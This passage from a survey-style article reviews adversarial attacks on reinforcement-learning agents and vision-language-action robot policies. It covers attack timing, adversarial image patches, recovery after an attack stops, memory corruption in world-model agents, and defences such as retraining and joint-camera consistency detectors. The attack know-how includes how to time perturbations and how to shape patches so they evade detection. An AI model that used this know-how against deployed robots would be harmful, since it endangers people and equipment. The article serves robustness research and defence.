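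Single perturbations therefore deserve most attention at steps that the agent can't undo, such as letting go of an object above a gap or turning into traffic. A robot may have only a few such steps in a task, and an average over randomly chosen steps would hide their effect. If perturbing one step of a 220-step task lowers the success probability by 60 percentage points and perturbing any other step has no effect, one perturbation at a random time lowers the success rate by only 0.3 points on average.

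### Counting the fewest perturbations

In *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) define an agent's *resilience* as the minimum number of perturbations needed to cause the greatest possible loss of return. Its *robustness* is the greatest loss that an attacker can cause with a fixed number of perturbations.

Resilience is estimated as the average number of actions that an attacker forces on the agent after being trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, the attacker either does nothing or forces the agent to take the action with the lowest expected return. The attacker loses one point for each forced action and, when the episode ends, receives all the points that the agent could still have earned.

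Behzadan and Hsu tested agents trained with three learning algorithms on CartPole, a task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent earns one point per step for up to 500 steps, and the episode ends early if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart moves too far.

| Agent | Average perturbations | Average loss, of 500 points | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|
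| DQN | 6.95 | 491.15 | 8.85 |
| PPO2 | 7.72 | 490.47 | 9.53 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 488.16 | 11.84 |

The agent earns one point per step, so the last column shows that the attacked episodes lasted only about 9 to 12 of a possible 500 steps. The attacker interfered in about three quarters or more of the steps that took place. The seven perturbations were therefore a burst at the start of the episode rather than a sparse attack, and the burst lasted long enough to tip the pole before the agent could straighten it.

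Behzadan and Hsu point out that most perturbations fell on the first steps, which they see as contradicting an assumption they attribute to Lin and colleagues, that attacks work best towards the end. The reward explains much of the difference. In CartPole, the agent loses 491 points if it fails at step 9 and only about 100 if it fails at step 400, so an attacker who wants the greatest loss has to attack immediately. The early timing therefore doesn't show that the pole is easiest to topple at the start. An attacker who only wanted the pole to fall could wait until it was already leaning, and might need fewer perturbations.

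In the robustness test, a few extra perturbations could greatly increase the damage. With at most five, the trained attacker reduced the DQN agent's score by 462.5 points, the PPO2 agent's by 268.2 and the A2C agent's by 224. The DQN agent therefore fell after about 38 steps on average, while the other two stayed up for more than 230. Two to four more perturbations made all three fail almost immediately.

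Such estimates can only err by being too high. If a trained attacker succeeds with seven perturbations, then seven are enough, but a better attacker might need only six. The small differences between the three agents are therefore weak grounds for ranking them. For a robot task that ends in success or failure, the greatest possible loss is failure, so resilience is the fewest perturbations that make the robot fail. A value of 1 means that there is at least one moment when the robot can't recover from a single perturbation.

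### What the attacker has to know and control

Small numbers like these depend on assumptions that random timing doesn't need. An attacker who strikes at random can ignore what the agent is doing, but one who chooses moments by value or preference needs the agent's internal estimates at every step. For the critical point attack, Sun and colleagues needed the agent's policy, a measure of danger for the task, and a prediction model trained on about 20 million frames. They trained their antagonist networks for the walking bodies on 8 million frames of interaction with the agent.

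An attacker can do without some of this access. In a second paper, *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) assume that the attacker can't see inside the agent but can watch its actions and rewards and has a copy of its environment. The attacker records 1,000 to 5,000 of the agent's decisions, trains an imitation of the agent on them, and uses it to work out which actions are worst. The attacks on CartPole agents needed only about 6 to 11 perturbations and lowered the agents' scores by at least 477 out of 500 points, so the attacker needed few observations to find the right moments.

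Both CartPole studies assume that every perturbation makes the agent take exactly the action the attacker wants. Sun and colleagues rely on an image attack that they credit with a 100% success rate, and they set no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. Their results therefore show how few wrong actions it takes to ruin an episode, but not how few slightly altered images it takes.

Behzadan and Hsu provide a rough check on this assumption. They computed small perturbations that fooled the imitation and tried them on the original agent. When the imitation was built from 5,000 recorded decisions, the perturbations changed the original agent's action on 156 to 175 of 500 steps, roughly a third. With 1,000 decisions, they changed it on only 3 to 75 steps, depending on the agent. An attack that has to force seven wrong actions within nine steps would rarely succeed at such rates. Larger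 perturbations might work more often, but they would be easier to notice.

The attacker also has to be fast. A step in the walking tasks lasts about 4 milliseconds, so an attacker who recognizes a decisive moment has little time to compute a perturbation before the moment passes. Kos and Song warn that image attacks based on iterative optimization, the kind that Lin and colleagues and Sun and colleagues used, are often extremely slow against agents. An attacker who prepares a perturbation in advance avoids this delay and only has to choose the timing during the episode.

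A random attacker avoids these problems with timing but needs more perturbations, and each additional one is another chance for someone to detect the attack. If the defender can't detect perturbed images, reducing the number of perturbations may not be worth the effort of timing them carefully, and the attacker can perturb every image.

### Timing in tests on robot policies

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments on games and simple simulated bodies that measure return. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 on robot manipulation policies, including VLAs, have varied several aspects of attack timing, but none seems to include a controlled comparison of random and chosen moments.

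*ANNIE* (2025) comes closest to this comparison in design. It attacks two robot policies, ACT and Baku, on every frame, every second frame or every third frame, and compares these schedules with an adaptive one. The adaptive attack uses a separate "leader" model, trained on about 240 recorded demonstrations per task to identify risky moments. The measures include the change in task success rate over 20 test sequences per scenario. The non-adaptive schedules are periodic, and even the sparsest never gives the agent more than two clean frames in a row. It is therefore close to a sustained attack and can't show what a few randomly scattered perturbations would do.

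*Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a set of tools for testing reinforcement-learning agents, includes tests on Ant, a simulated four-legged body. Perturbing Ant's actions more often at the same strength lowered the reward more. Because the number of perturbations changed along with their spacing, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of the total amount of interference. The tools let a tester interfere at any step, so they could be used to test attacks at randomly drawn steps.

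In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu and colleagues vary how long a patch stays in a VLA's view and find that longer exposure leaves the robot less able to recover. This result is about duration and doesn't show whether a short attack does more harm at some moments than at others.

The large fall in task success under uninterrupted attacks is well documented. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) added one fixed pattern to every camera image given to robot policies trained by imitation. The table shows task success rates for three of the five policies they tested, over 150 episodes per condition. In Lift, the robot picks up a cube; in Can, it moves a soda can into a small bin; and in Square, it fits a square nut onto a rod.

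| Policy | Lift, clean → attacked | Can, clean → attacked | Square, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BET | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

A random pattern within the same per-pixel limit hardly affected Diffusion Policy, which still succeeded in 96% to 100% of episodes, so constant interference alone was not enough to make it fail.

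Kalra and colleagues attribute the better results in Lift to its larger margin for error, since a gripper can grasp a cube slightly off-center and still lift it, while a nut has to line up with its rod. This fits the idea of thin margins. But the attack was present at every moment, so we can't tell from these results whether the robots failed at one decisive step, such as the grasp or the insertion, or drifted off course long before it.

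A test of timing would have to separate these possibilities. *Imagining Recovery* (2026), which studies accidents rather than attacks, has a useful method for placing disturbances at comparable moments. It runs each VLA without interference to measure how long a phase of the task lasts, such as the time between lifting an object and releasing it, then introduces a disturbance 30%, 55% or 75% of the way through that phase. One type of disturbance opens the gripper while the robot is carrying the object, and another tips the object over. Using a fixed step number would make the comparison unfair, because one policy may already be carrying the object at step 60 while a slower one is still reaching for it.

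The same design could use an attacker's perturbation instead of the accident. The tester would alter the same number of images in every condition. One condition would alter images at random moments, and another would choose the moments by predicted damage. A third would alter consecutive images from a random starting time, to separate the effect of timing from the effect of a burst. The count should include only images that the policy reads, since altering skipped frames would make random timing look weaker than it is.

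## Does the harm end when the attack stops?

Once an attacker removes a patch, the robot's camera images are correct again, but the arm and the bowl are still where the wrong actions left them. The robot has also used up some of its steps. If its policy keeps a memory of past images, the false ones may still influence it.

Suppose an attack stops at step k, before the task is complete, and the only reward is 1 for completing the task. Adding up the terms of the performance difference lemma then gives

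expected loss = V₀(s₀) − E[Vₖ(sₖ)],

where sₖ is the state at the moment the attack stops, including the agent's memory. A wrong action therefore costs nothing unless it lowers the recoverability of that state. The robot may have lost the ability to recover by that moment without having visibly failed, like the agent with the weak motor in the one-variable example.

A test that keeps the patch in view throughout can't measure this loss. A robot that fails such a test might have completed the task if the patch had disappeared halfway, or it might have been beyond recovery by then.

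### Removing the patch and restarting

Wu and colleagues designed the experiments in *Beyond Patch Removal* to tell these cases apart. They ran OpenVLA-OFT on two groups of LIBERO tasks, LIBERO-Long and LIBERO-Goal, with 100 episodes in each. The patch came from EDPA, an attack introduced in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). They computed the 50-by-50-pixel square in advance and pasted it into the same place in every image from both cameras. When the patch stayed for the whole episode, the success rate fell from 91% to 9% on LIBERO-Long and from 94% to 20% on LIBERO-Goal.

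A patch can be in view for some time before it changes the robot's behavior much, so Wu and colleagues measured the length of an attack from its *onset*. Before each new action chunk, they computed the policy's actions with and without the patch and took the average difference. They did the same with a patch of random content and used the 95th percentile of those differences as a threshold. The onset is the first chunk at which the adversarial patch's difference exceeds this threshold and does so again at the next chunk, which avoids counting an isolated jump. The median onset was at step 58 on LIBERO-Long and step 10 on LIBERO-Goal.

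They then removed the patch at the onset, or one, two or five chunks later, and let the same policy continue for its remaining steps. Five chunks are 40 steps, or two seconds of movement.

The policy and the simulator are deterministic, so each saved state leads either to success or to failure, and a tiny error in restoring it could change the outcome. LIBERO's standard snapshot omits the internal command of the gripper's controller, the observation at the time of saving, and some variables that determine where fixtures stand and how the scene looks. Leaving out the gripper command could change the first action after the restart by 0.148 on the normalized action scale, and leaving out the fixture variables could change pixels by up to 198 of 255 brightness levels. Wu and colleagues added the missing items and used only saved states from which a replay exactly reproduced the original actions,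 final step and outcome.

Their saved states contain no policy memory, and the replays were exact without it. Any harm that persists after the restart must therefore come from the state of the arm, its controller and the objects.

### Four comparisons

A low recovery rate after an attack could have several ordinary causes. Wu and colleagues tested them with four comparison runs, each restarted at the same step of the same episode as the attacked run.

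| Comparison run | What happens before the restart | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | No interference | Too few steps are left, even for an undisturbed robot |
| Random patch | A patch of the same size, in the same place, with random content | Hiding part of the view is enough |
| Matched size | Clean images, but actions with errors as large as the patch causes, in a new random direction at each chunk | Large errors are enough |
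| Fixed direction | The same, with one random direction for the whole episode | Large errors that keep pushing the same way are enough |

For example, if the patch changes the numbers in an action by 0.2 on average at some chunk, the last two runs add an error that also averages 0.2 at that chunk.

The table below gives the share of episodes in which the robot completed the task after the restart. It omits the clean runs because they all succeeded. Since a clean restart only replays the clean run, their success means that the comparison contains only episodes the robot completes without interference.

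| Task group and time of removal | Episodes | Adversarial patch | Random patch | Matched size | Fixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, onset | 77 | 77.9% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| Long, 1 chunk later | 75 | 70.7% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Long, 2 chunks later | 74 | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| Long, 5 chunks later | 69 | 36.2% | 95.7% | 89.9% | 87.0% |
| Goal, onset | 93 | 96.8% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% |
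| Goal, 1 chunk later | 92 | 93.5% | 97.8% | 94.6% | 96.7% |
| Goal, 2 chunks later | 92 | 75.0% | 96.7% | 95.7% | 92.4% |
| Goal, 5 chunks later | 89 | 39.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 85.4% |

On LIBERO-Long, two seconds under the patch after onset roughly halved the robot's chance of completing the task. Errors of the same size in random directions had little lasting effect. The gap between the patch and the fixed-direction errors was 50.7 percentage points on LIBERO-Long (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3) and 46.1 points on LIBERO-Goal. The patch did worse than fixed-direction errors in all ten LIBERO-Long tasks and in nine of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, with no difference in the tenth, so the result isn't due to a few unusual tasks.

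The number of episodes shrinks because an episode counts only if all the runs being compared still have a valid state at that point. The loss of easier episodes could explain only a small part of the fall in the recovery rate. At onset, 60 of 77 attacked LIBERO-Long episodes (78%) recovered, compared with 25 of 69 (36%) five chunks later. Even if all eight missing episodes would have recovered, the later rate would be 33 of 77 (43%).

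On LIBERO-Long, more than a fifth of the attacked episodes were already unrecoverable at onset. The patch had usually been in view for dozens of steps by then, and errors below the threshold had probably started to move the arm off its path. On LIBERO-Goal, where the median onset was at the first chunk examined, the patch had hardly any time to affect the arm, and nearly all episodes were still recoverable.

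### Out of steps, with everything still on the table

Wu and colleagues report that every failure occurred because the robot ran out of steps, and that no object left the workspace in any run. They conclude that the attack mostly reduced the robot's ability to finish in time and did not change the scene irreversibly.

Many of the robots that ran out of steps may have been stuck rather than slow, for instance repeating a grasp that didn't work. If the experiments used the usual limits of 520 steps for LIBERO-Long and 300 for LIBERO-Goal, the median episode had more than 400 steps left on LIBERO-Long and about 250 on LIBERO-Goal when the patch disappeared after five chunks. A robot that needed only a few extra seconds to return to its path would often have had enough time. Repeating the failed runs with a longer limit would show how many robots were slow and how many were stuck.

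Objects can also end up in a position the robot can't deal with while staying in the workspace, such as a bowl lying upside down. On LIBERO-Long this may explain some of the failures, because the attacked arm touched the scene for 8.9 steps on average, compared with 3.9 steps with the random patch and 0.5 steps in the clean runs. (These counts apparently cover the time before the restart, since no robot can complete the tasks without touching anything.)

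On LIBERO-Goal, however, the recovery rate fell to 39.3% even though the arm hardly touched anything in any of the runs. Untouched objects stay where they were, so most of the harm there must lie in the arm's own position. An arm in midair can physically move back, so the likely obstacle is that the policy has no suitable response in that position, perhaps because its training data included few or no such positions. Simchowitz and colleagues analyzed this gap in demonstrations, but the LIBERO experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

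### Why a steady push is not enough

In the one-variable example, five pushes in the same direction ended the episode, while alternating pushes mostly cancelled out. The adversarial patch tends to cause errors that point the same way. Wu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between errors at neighboring chunks, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. On LIBERO-Long, it averaged 0.81 for the adversarial patch and 0.37 for the random patch. On LIBERO-Goal, the averages were 0.70 and 0.24.

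A constant direction isn't all that matters. If it were, the fixed-direction errors, whose similarity is 1 by design, should have done at least as much harm, yet 87.0% of those LIBERO-Long episodes recovered. The one-variable example can't explain this because its error can only grow or shrink along a single line. An arm can move and turn in several directions, and many steady pushes do little harm. For example, a slight upward push on the way to the bowl matters little, while a sideways push just before the grasp can make the gripper miss.

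A cosine of 0.81 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, so the push from the patch also changes direction gradually. The push may depend on the robot's situation, for example by opposing whatever correction the policy would make next, which a fixed random direction can't do. Wu and colleagues say their experiments don't identify the mechanism. One could test this explanation by holding the patch's error in the direction it had at onset. If recovery stayed high, that would suggest the change of direction matters. If recovery fell to the level seen with the patch, the initial direction would be enough to explain the patch's effect.

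The artificial errors also match those from the patch only in their average size across all the numbers in an action, which for this policy are three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. An error concentrated in the gripper can have the same average as one spread evenly over all seven but a very different effect. The simulator also limits actions to the permitted range after the artificial errors are added, so some of these errors may have been smaller in practice than those from the patch. Neither point makes it likely that the 50-point gap would disappear, but both make it harder to attribute the whole gap to the timing and direction of the errors.

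### The same test on the older OpenVLA

OpenVLA-OFT commits to eight actions at a time, which could make persistent errors worse. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment on the original OpenVLA, which instead produces its actions as a series of discrete symbols. This policy was much weaker to begin with. On LIBERO-Long, it completed 54.2% of episodes without interference, 24.2% with a random patch in view throughout and 0.8% with the adversarial patch.

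When the patch was removed at onset, the policy recovered in 29.4% of 34 episodes with the adversarial patch and 55.9% with the random one. When it was removed five chunks later, the rates were 3.0% and 42.4% of 33 episodes, a gap of 39.4 points (confidence interval 24.2 to 57.6). The interval is wide because each episode accounts for 3.0 points. This policy was not tested with errors of matched size or fixed direction, so the comparison rules out only the hiding of part of the view as an explanation for the gap.

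The random patch also did lasting damage, since more than half of its episodes were lost by the second measurement. An ordinary obstruction lasting a few seconds can therefore prevent a weak policy from recovering, and adversarial design increases the harm.

The two policies share the same underlying vision-language model, so it isn't known whether robots built on other models would be equally slow to recover. Every adversarial patch in these experiments also came from the EDPA method. Wu and colleagues inserted the patches digitally and at a fixed place in the image, whereas a printed patch on a table changes its apparent size and angle as the wrist camera moves. They tested no physical robot. A real arm would also bring risks that the simulation doesn't count, such as a collision that damages the gripper. (They trained an add-on to help the robot recover as well, which the next section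 discusses.)

### A joint that locks and comes free

Faults that aren't attacks can also leave a robot unable to complete its task after they end. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, locked one joint of a simulated robot arm for a set number of steps, then freed it and let the policy continue. The longer the fault had lasted, the less often the robot completed the task. They plot this decline but don't give the numbers in the text.

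The images were correct throughout, so they showed that the arm wasn't moving as commanded. The policy still didn't compensate well enough to keep the arm near its usual path. Jo and colleagues conclude that the fault gradually takes the arm into states unlike those the policy normally encounters, after which the policy may not recover even if the arm works properly again.

This experiment supports the general link between longer disturbances and loss of recoverability, but it isolates the cause less closely than the matched comparisons do. A longer fault also leaves fewer steps in the episode, and Jo and colleagues don't describe a control run, either undisturbed or equally delayed, with the same number of steps left. Some of the decline could therefore come from lost time.

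The curve may also combine very different cases. When one joint stayed locked for the whole episode, the VLA π₀.₅ completed between 0% and 86.9% of tasks, depending on the joint. The average over the seven joints was 48.4%, compared with 96.6% without a fault. The joint with the 0% rate mainly moves the arm up and down, and many of the tasks are physically impossible when it is locked.

Some failures occurred even though the task was still physically possible. When Jo and colleagues raised the friction in one joint to 150 times its normal value, the arm could still reach every position, but the average success rate of π₀.₅ fell to 61.4%. The policy issued commands suited to a normal arm, the arm moved differently, and the mismatch accumulated.

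Recomputing each motion for the remaining joints, so that the gripper still moves toward the intended position, didn't help. Even when the method was given the identity of the locked joint, the average success rate went from 48.6% to 46.8%. Jo and colleagues attribute this to small leftover errors and unusual arm postures that add up over the episode, although each motion is closer to the intended one. They also trained a small network to steer the arm back toward its fault-free path while the joint was still locked, which raised the average from 48.4% to 55.2%.

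They also found that a locked joint takes the robot through different states than random noise in its commands does. They show this only in a two-dimensional projection of the data, which can distort distances. But the result, like the patch experiments, suggests that the size of an error is a poor guide to how well an agent can recover from the resulting state.

### Can a false image stay in memory?

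The harm in these robot experiments lay in the physical situation. An agent with a memory could in principle suffer even if the attack left its body and surroundings in perfect order. Agents with a *world model*, a network that learns to predict how the surroundings respond to actions, usually have such a memory. At each step, the agent updates it by a rule of the form

mₜ = F(mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where mₜ is the memory, aₜ₋₁ the last action and xₜ the new image, and it chooses its next action from mₜ instead of directly from the image. A false image at step 100 changes m₁₀₀, which is part of the input to m₁₀₁, and so on, even if all later images are correct.

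How long the effect lasts depends on how much each update relies on the old memory. Suppose an agent estimates its error with a running average that gives 90% weight to the old estimate and 10% to the new reading. One false reading that is off by 1 shifts the estimate by 0.1, and the shift then halves about every seven steps. Twenty such readings in a row shift the estimate by 0.88, and it is still off by 0.11 after 20 correct readings. This kind of corruption fades by itself, unlike a bowl that has moved, but it can still do lasting harm if the agent acts on the wrong estimate in the meantime.

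Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested four agents of this type, all variants of a design called Dreamer. On four simulated control tasks with a continuous score, they attacked either every frame, only the first half of the episode, only the second half, or frames at regular intervals. They used five attacks, all with full access to the agent. Two targeted the agent's choice of action and one targeted its estimate of future reward. The other two were meant to push its memory away from the correct value and to make the new image conflict with the prediction from memory, respectively.

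The table shows scores for the two agents with complete figures, averaged over the five attacks and over perturbation strengths from zero to 0.12 per pixel. A score of 1 would mean a perfect result at every strength.

| Frames attacked | R2-Dreamer, random noise | R2-Dreamer, attacks | Dreamer-InfoNCE, random noise | Dreamer-InfoNCE, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
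| First half | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Second half | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Every second frame | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Attacking the first half did more harm than attacking the second half, although both attacks altered the same number of frames. The other two agents, Dreamer and Dreamer-Pro, show the same order under the attack that makes images conflict with the memory's predictions. Dreamer scored 0.75 when the first half was attacked and 0.80 when the second half was, and Dreamer-Pro scored 0.70 and 0.78. Zhang and colleagues take the difference as evidence that early perturbations corrupt the memory and continue to affect decisions after the attack stops.

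An agent without memory could produce the same difference. If an attack makes a simulated walker fall over in the first half of an episode, the walker loses points while it gets up, but if it falls at the end of the second half, the episode ends before those losses occur. In a task that begins with reaching a target, an early attack also delays when the agent starts to earn points, while a late attack begins when the agent is already in position.

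The scores also suggest that most of the harm ended with the attack. R2-Dreamer scored 0.96 with light noise on every sixth frame, which can stand in for its undisturbed performance. If the agent recovered at once, and if a full-length attack does its damage evenly over time, a first-half attack should give the average of 0.52 and 0.96, which is 0.74. If the agent never recovered, the score should stay close to 0.52. The actual score of 0.71 is much closer to immediate recovery. For Dreamer-InfoNCE, the expected scores are 0.70 with immediate recovery and about 0.44 with none, and the actual score is 0.64. The assumption of even damage is crude, so these numbers give only a rough idea of how much harm persists.

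### Telling memory and body apart

The attack that pushes the memory off course does not show the largest difference between the halves, though one might expect it to if corrupted memory were the main reason for that difference. For R2-Dreamer, this attack scored 0.72 in the first half and 0.78 in the second, a difference of 0.06, while the average difference over all five attacks was 0.07. An attack that only tries to make the agent's choice of action more random showed a difference of 0.11. For Dreamer-InfoNCE, the memory attack's difference was equal to the average of 0.13. This is weak evidence against the memory explanation, because every false image passes through the memory of these agents, whatever the attack aims at.

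With the memory attack on every sixth frame, R2-Dreamer scored 0.96, the same as with random noise, and Dreamer-InfoNCE scored 0.93, compared with 0.95 for random noise. Five clean frames were apparently enough to undo most of one attacked frame's effect on the memory, or else that effect was too small to change the agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that clean images correct the memory if they arrive often enough. But attacking every sixth frame also means attacking fewer frames, so the tests don't separate the effect of the clean intervals from the effect of fewer attacks.

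An attack designed to have lasting effects might influence the agent for longer. *Adversarial attacks against world models*, an earlier study by members of the same team, describes an attack that uses several frames to compute a perturbation. Its stated aim is to exploit the agent's memory so that changing a single frame influences later decisions. But a later decision can change because the memory is wrong or because the agent's body is now somewhere else, and a drop in performance isn't enough to tell which.

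The state-restoration method could settle this if a tester also applied it to the memory. During the attack, the tester would run a second copy of the memory on the clean images from the same episode, using the actions the agent actually took, so that the copy held what the agent should remember. When the attack stopped, the tester would restart the agent twice from the same physical state, once with the corrupted memory and once with the correct one. Any difference in outcome would come from memory alone. If the agent with the correct memory still did worse than in an undisturbed run with the same number of steps left, the physical state would account for the remaining loss.

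## What helps an agent recover, and how soon must help come?

Removing a patch doesn't move the arm back, so a defence can come too late even if it works perfectly from then on. Suppose an attacker adds a push of 0.7 to the error in the one-variable example at every step. The error reaches 2.91 after the eighth push and passes the failure limit of 3 with the ninth. A defence that halves all later pushes saves the agent if it starts after the eighth push, because the error then shrinks toward 1.75, but starting after the ninth is too late because the episode has already ended.

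Training a policy so that perturbed images change its actions less corresponds to halving the pushes. Designers can also add a detector that finds the perturbed part of an image and removes its influence, or train the policy on the states that attacks produce so that it corrects errors better. In the example, multiplying the error by 0.6 instead of 0.8 at each correction would also keep the error below 1.75, even with pushes of 0.7.

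### Practice with perturbed images

In 2017, Kos and Song let a trained Pong agent continue its training while they added random noise or adversarial perturbations to every frame. With enough noise or strong enough perturbations, the agent became more resistant to their image attack. Training on adversarial perturbations also protected it against perturbations much larger and smaller than those it had trained on. However, the retrained networks still switched between actions after tiny changes to an image, perhaps more often than the original. Kos and Song warned that slower, iterative attacks might still work.

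Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, varied how often the attack occurred during training. They trained agents on Breakout and Pong until their scores were near their maximum, then perturbed each observation with a fixed probability while the agents kept learning.

| Chance of perturbing each observation | Return as training continued | Later play without an attack |
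|---|---|---|
| 20% or 40% | Fell, then recovered | Almost as good as the original agent |
| 80% or 100% | Did not recover during the experiment | Much worse |

The agents could therefore adapt to intermittent attacks but not to nearly constant ones, with the limit at an attack rate somewhere between 40% and 80%. Behzadan and Munir suggest that an agent has to collect enough perturbed examples before its training reflects them, since it learns from random samples of its stored experience. This could explain why the return fell before it recovered, but not why the highest rates prevented recovery, because the agent collects perturbed examples faster at those rates. Frequent perturbations may also leave the agent with few reliable learning targets, since it calculates those from the observations it receives.

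Agents that had trained under attack also did better than ordinary ones when Behzadan and Munir perturbed every frame during play. But the test used the same type and strength of perturbation as the training. These agents also recovered in a different sense, by changing their networks over many games. A robot with a fixed network can't do this during an episode, so its training has to prepare it.

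In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues prepared OpenVLA in this way against their own EDPA patches. They retrained only the visual encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into numerical features. They trained it to give a patched image the same features that the original encoder gave the clean version, and to keep the features of clean images unchanged. During training, they kept improving the patch and restarted it from random pixels every 1,000 steps, so that the encoder wouldn't learn to resist only one patch.

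The table gives task success rates before and after retraining. UADA is an older patch attack designed to make the policy's actions as different as possible from the correct ones.

| Task group | No attack | EDPA | UADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9% → 82.1% | 0% → 60.6% | 1.1% → 34.6% |
| Object | 88.0% → 82.7% | 0% → 41.4% | 7.5% → 41.2% |
| Goal | 73.1% → 77.2% | 0% → 26.1% | 1.4% → 8.4% |
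| Long | 51.9% → 51.0% | 0% → 8.8% | 0.4% → 2.6% |

Retraining the encoder raised average success under EDPA from 0% to 34%, but lowered it by about 1.5 points when there was no attack. With a random patch in view, success rose from 53% to 73%, as high as with no patch. The retrained encoder can therefore handle an ordinary obstruction, but most attempts still fail when the patch is adversarial.

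The patch may keep causing occasional serious mistakes, which would explain the small gain on the longest tasks. If an attack causes an irreparable mistake at 10% of looks and a defence reduces this to 2%, the chance of avoiding any such mistake rises from 5% to 57% in a task with 28 looks, but from 0.1% to only 27% in a task with 65 looks. Length can't explain all the differences, though, because results were much worse on Goal tasks than on Object tasks, which have nearly the same step limit.

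Protection against other patches was uneven. The encoder had not trained on UADA or UPA, two older attacks, and average success reached only 22% under UADA but 39% under UPA. A more serious objection is that an attacker who knows about the retraining can compute new patches against the new encoder. It is unclear from the main results whether the EDPA patches in the test were computed against the new encoder or the old one. If they were computed against the old one, the 34% overstates the protection.

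### Comparing the camera with the joints

A patch can change the camera image, but not the readings from the sensors in the robot's joints. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, rely on this difference to detect attacks. They use the joint readings, the arm's known shape and the camera's calibrated position to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, then compare that position with the one indicated by the policy's own visual features.

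To find the arm in the features, they first use clean images to measure the average and the spread of the features in regions that show the robot and in regions that show the background. In a new image, each region k gets a weight wₖ, which is larger the more its features resemble the robot rather than the background. The weights sum to 1. The discrepancy is

D = √(Σ wₖdₖ²),

where dₖ is the distance from region k to the nearest region where the arm should be. If 90% of the weight lies on the arm and 10% on a patch 100 pixels away, D is about 32 pixels. On a clean image, it should be close to zero.

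The method relies on a common effect of patches that work across many tasks. Some produce features that resemble a second robot arm, while others suppress the features of the real one. Xu and colleagues had already noticed that their patches looked like robot arms, and suspected that the visual encoders had become too specialized in arms because nearly all the training images show one.

When D exceeds a threshold, the defence finds the image regions that contribute most to D, excluding the arm's expected position. It then blocks the policy's attention to these regions, a few at a time, until D falls below the threshold or the defence reaches its limit on how much of the image it can hide. This requires no retraining.

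The table shows task success rates averaged over the four LIBERO groups, with 100 episodes per group. VLA-Hijack is a patch attack that suppresses the features of the real arm. The "second arm" attack adds another, natural-looking robot arm to the image.

| Policy | Attack | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 68% | 68% |
| OpenVLA | EDPA | 0.3% | 62% |
| OpenVLA | VLA-Hijack | 2% | 62% |
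| OpenVLA | Second arm | 4% | 60% |
| π₀ | None | 92% | 92% |
| π₀ | EDPA | 82% | 92% |
| π₀ | VLA-Hijack | 21% | 89% |
| π₀ | Second arm | 45% | 83% |

The defence restored most of the lost performance without lowering the average success rate on clean images, so false alarms were either rare or mostly harmless. On OpenVLA's longest tasks, success under EDPA rose from 1% to 45%, compared with 53% without an attack. Xu and colleagues reached only 8.8% by retraining the encoder. The patches in the two studies may have differed in strength, but both reduced the undefended policy's success to almost zero.

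The benefit of the joint readings is clearest with the second arm. Wang and colleagues measured how often each detector scored a randomly chosen attacked image higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where guessing would give 50%. On OpenVLA, their method achieved 97% for the second arm. Of five detectors that used only the image, the best achieved 78% and the other four between 50% and 53%, presumably because the added arm looks natural.

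Wang and colleagues also tested the defence on a real robot arm putting a toy duck into a bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack, in 5 of 20 with a patch, and in 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. The detector flagged the patch in all 20 defended trials.

An attacker who knows how the detector works could try to keep D small. Wang and colleagues modelled this by adding D to UADA's objective, so that the patch had to disrupt the robot's actions while avoiding detection. The patch was harmful but easy to detect when avoiding detection had a low weight, and raising the weight made it harder to detect but left it little more harmful than random noise. A patch that had to preserve the robot's visual features showed the same trade-off. These results are encouraging, but they cover one type of attack against one policy in one group of tasks, and a different search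 might find a patch that is both harmful and hard to detect.

The detector also misses some attacks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a patch could change how the policy perceives the bowl without affecting how it perceives the arm. The altered instructions described earlier should also go undetected, because the camera and joint readings still match while the robot carries out the wrong command. And if an attacker can falsify the joint readings, the detector has no reliable reference to compare with the camera.

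### Half a second or two seconds

The detector checks every image separately, so it can in principle respond to the first image that contains a patch. Wang and colleagues didn't test what happens if the response comes later. Wu and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Patch Removal* with a different kind of help, an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that changes how OpenVLA-OFT acts while a patch is in view.

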